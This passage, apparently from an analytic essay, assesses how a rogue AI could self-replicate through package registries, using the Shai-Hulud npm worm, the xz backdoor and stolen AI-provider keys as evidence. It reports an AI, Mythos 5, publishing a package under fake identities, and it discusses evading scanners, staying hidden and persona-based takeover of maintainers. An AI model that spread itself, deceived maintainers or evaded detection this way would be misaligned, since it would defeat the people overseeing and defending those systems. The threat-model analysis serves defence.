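A small agent avoids the size problem because its model runs somewhere else. The agent needs little more than a network connection, so almost any of the miners' machines could run it. The OpenClaw agent in the hijacked Cline release was of this kind.

The agent's weakness is the account it uses to reach the model. If thousands of agents share one account, the provider can stop them all by closing it. If the rogue AI runs the model on its own server, shutting down that server stops the agents. A miner similarly depends on its pool, but a banned miner can move to another pool and lose very little. An agent that has to switch to a different model may no longer be the same AI in any useful sense.

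An agent with enough stolen keys to AI services would not depend on one account, which could make it harder to stop. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes SANDWORM_MODE, a campaign of at least 19 malicious npm packages that collected keys for nine AI model providers. But each key has an owner who may notice the charges, and the provider can see the requests. As keys stopped working, the agent would have to steal new ones.

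A foothold, such as docker123321's remote-control images or the program in the hijacked axios releases, needs even less. It uses almost no processor time and may later lead to passwords, data or a graphics card. It can't act on its own, so it is useful only while the AI is running somewhere else and can reach it.

A foothold also lasts only as long as the machine it is on, and a build server may exist for only minutes. For an AI trying to spread through registries, the most valuable thing on many machines would be permission to publish more packages.

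### Getting code accepted

Registries still let strangers publish, and those strangers have included an AI, Mythos 5. But ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports that npm now holds each new release for 5 to 15 minutes while an automated system checks it for malware. In September 2026, four releases passed this check even though they contained a malicious file identical to one used in a large attack in May. Charlie Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, called matching a known file "a lookup, not a hard problem." Since npm's system missed that file, there is little reason to expect it to catch new ones reliably.

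The first premise therefore holds for all three payloads. Even a full copy of the AI could arrive through a small package if the package can download the weights from elsewhere.

### Shai-Hulud and reach

A new package from an unknown account usually reaches few people, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The fastest way to reach more machines is through packages that people already install, and malware can now find those packages by itself.

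The best-known example is Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads without anyone directing each step). Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* dates the worm's first appearance to September 2025. The worm looks for npm publishing keys on the machines where it runs. When it finds one, it lists the packages the key can publish, adds itself to them and publishes new versions. Anyone who installs one of these versions may pass the worm on in the same way.

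The largest single burst came on May 19, 2026. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits @antv Ecosystem, 639 Compromised npm Package Versions* (2026) counted 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, published in about an hour. Most belonged to AntV, a family of charting tools. Microsoft (2026) describes how the attack spread to other libraries through their dependencies. One affected package, echarts-for-react, had about 1.1 million weekly downloads.

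Socket ties the affected packages to a single maintainer's account, so the 639 versions mostly show how much a script can publish from one stolen account, rather than a worm spreading among hundreds of victims. Snyk's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits AntV* (2026) counted more than 300 versions in a 22-minute burst. Since 639 versions is almost two for each of the 323 packages, Snyk may have counted only the first of two rounds.

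Together, the packages had about 16 million downloads a week, or about 95,000 an hour on average. As with other hijacks, this figure includes downloads of older, clean versions. Nobody knows how many machines ran the worm, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*.

When the worm stole a working GitHub login key, it could create a repository under the victim's account and store stolen data there. Socket found about 1,900 repositories with the worm's marker. This count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because one victim can have several repositories and victims without a usable key have none. It is still better evidence than downloads, because the worm needed stolen credentials to create each repository.

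After an earlier wave in May, the worm's source code appeared on GitHub, and people copied it before GitHub removed it. ITPro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’* reports on Chaindrop, a later variant that infected 1,381 versions of 444 packages. Together, those packages had more than two billion downloads a month.

Software can already spread widely through registries with no AI involved and no person choosing each target. The second premise holds for code that gets into popular packages. It holds less well for a full copy of an AI, because Shai-Hulud mainly reaches developers' machines and build servers. Few of these could run a large model, and the build servers may be shut down before a 70-minute download finishes.

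### The xz backdoor and concealment

The worms spread widely but did not go unseen. Socket's systems detected the May 19 versions in a median of 6.7 minutes. This is consistent with the earlier cases, in which no malicious release with more than 100,000 downloads stayed available for a full day.

Some attackers have tried to delay discovery. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* says the SANDWORM_MODE malware waited 48 to 96 hours on a developer's machine before starting its second stage, which included spreading. Socket found it anyway, and Cloudflare, GitHub and npm shut down the accounts and services it relied on. Malware can also stay on a machine after a user uninstalls the package that delivered it, as parts of the Shai-Hulud version that Akamai analyzed did.

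The best-known attempt to spread code widely and unseen was much slower, and targeted XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on nearly all Linux systems. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending its developer, Lasse Collin, useful improvements. Other accounts, probably also fake, complained during 2022 that the project was moving too slowly and urged Collin to let someone else help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and started publishing releases.

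In February 2024, Jia Tan published a release of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor. On many Linux servers, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the program that handles remote logins. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on March 29, 2024.

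The backdoor had been available for almost five weeks, much longer than the malicious releases of popular npm and PyPI packages. But it had mostly reached test versions of Linux systems, not the stable versions that run on most servers. After two and a half years of work, the attacker had got a backdoor into software used almost everywhere, but Freund found it before most of the software's users received it.

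It is hard to say how reassuring this is, because Freund found the backdoor when it slowed his machine down, and a better-made one might not have. A similar attempt could have succeeded elsewhere without anyone finding out.

Mythos 5 tried a crude version of the same approach with its fake identities, as did GPT-6 Astra in simulations, but neither case shows that a model could keep up a convincing persona for years. An AI could, however, run many personas at once with little effort, whereas a person has to spend much of their time on each. The AI would also have to keep running throughout those years.

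How easily an AI could hide on the machines it reached depends on the payload. A foothold can stay inactive for months. A small agent produces regular traffic to a model provider, but so do many ordinary programs. A full copy of the AI is the easiest to notice. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual graphics card activity and new model servers as signs defenders could look for, but they note that these are normal at companies that work with AI.

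In their tests, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. They compare this with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. A chain of copies could go through 240 to 480 generations in that time, but it would almost certainly run out of targets first. The comparison probably also overstates the AI's advantage, because Mandiant's figure covers many intruders who were less conspicuous than a program that copies about 119 GB to each new machine.

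### Objections and replies

One objection is that the miners survived because nobody cared enough to remove them. A miner uses some of its victim's electricity and processor time. Docker Hub's operator, cloud companies and governments would presumably search far more thoroughly for a rogue AI than anyone has searched for XMRig, if they learned that one was spreading through the registry.

This is a good reason not to take the miners' years on Docker Hub as a forecast. But defenders would first have to know what they were dealing with. Nobody appears to have noticed that an AI had published Mythos 5's package until Anthropic searched its own records. Defenders have also worked hard against Shai-Hulud, and new waves still appeared for a year. Defenders would probably do well against agents that depend on one provider or server. They would have more trouble with full copies, which need no outside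 service once they are running and aren't affected by removal from a registry.

The past record may understate the danger, because an AI could vary its packages more than a script can. It could write a different package for every target, each with its own purpose and description, and answer maintainers' questions. SANDWORM_MODE already contained a component for rewriting its own code with a language model, although its operators had switched it off. Publishing faster than a script is unlikely to make much difference, since a script already published more than ten malicious versions a minute in May 2026.

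Varying the code between packages would help an attacker most against scanners that look for known files. It would help less against scanners that check what a package does, because a package that steals publishing keys has to read them and send them somewhere, however its code is written. But npm's scanner let an exact copy through, so an attacker may not need much variety yet.

Registries could also use AI to defend themselves. A language-model detector such as IntelGuard could check every upload, which no human team could do. But because so few uploads are malicious, even IntelGuard's false alarms would outnumber its correct ones, and someone would have to decide which packages to block.

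Better models could reduce the false alarms and take over some of those decisions. Defenders also have an advantage whichever side has the better model, because every upload goes through the registry, which can hold it back. npm has started to use this advantage, but Docker Hub mostly hasn't. A detector at the registry also does nothing about copies on mirrors or on machines that have already installed the package.
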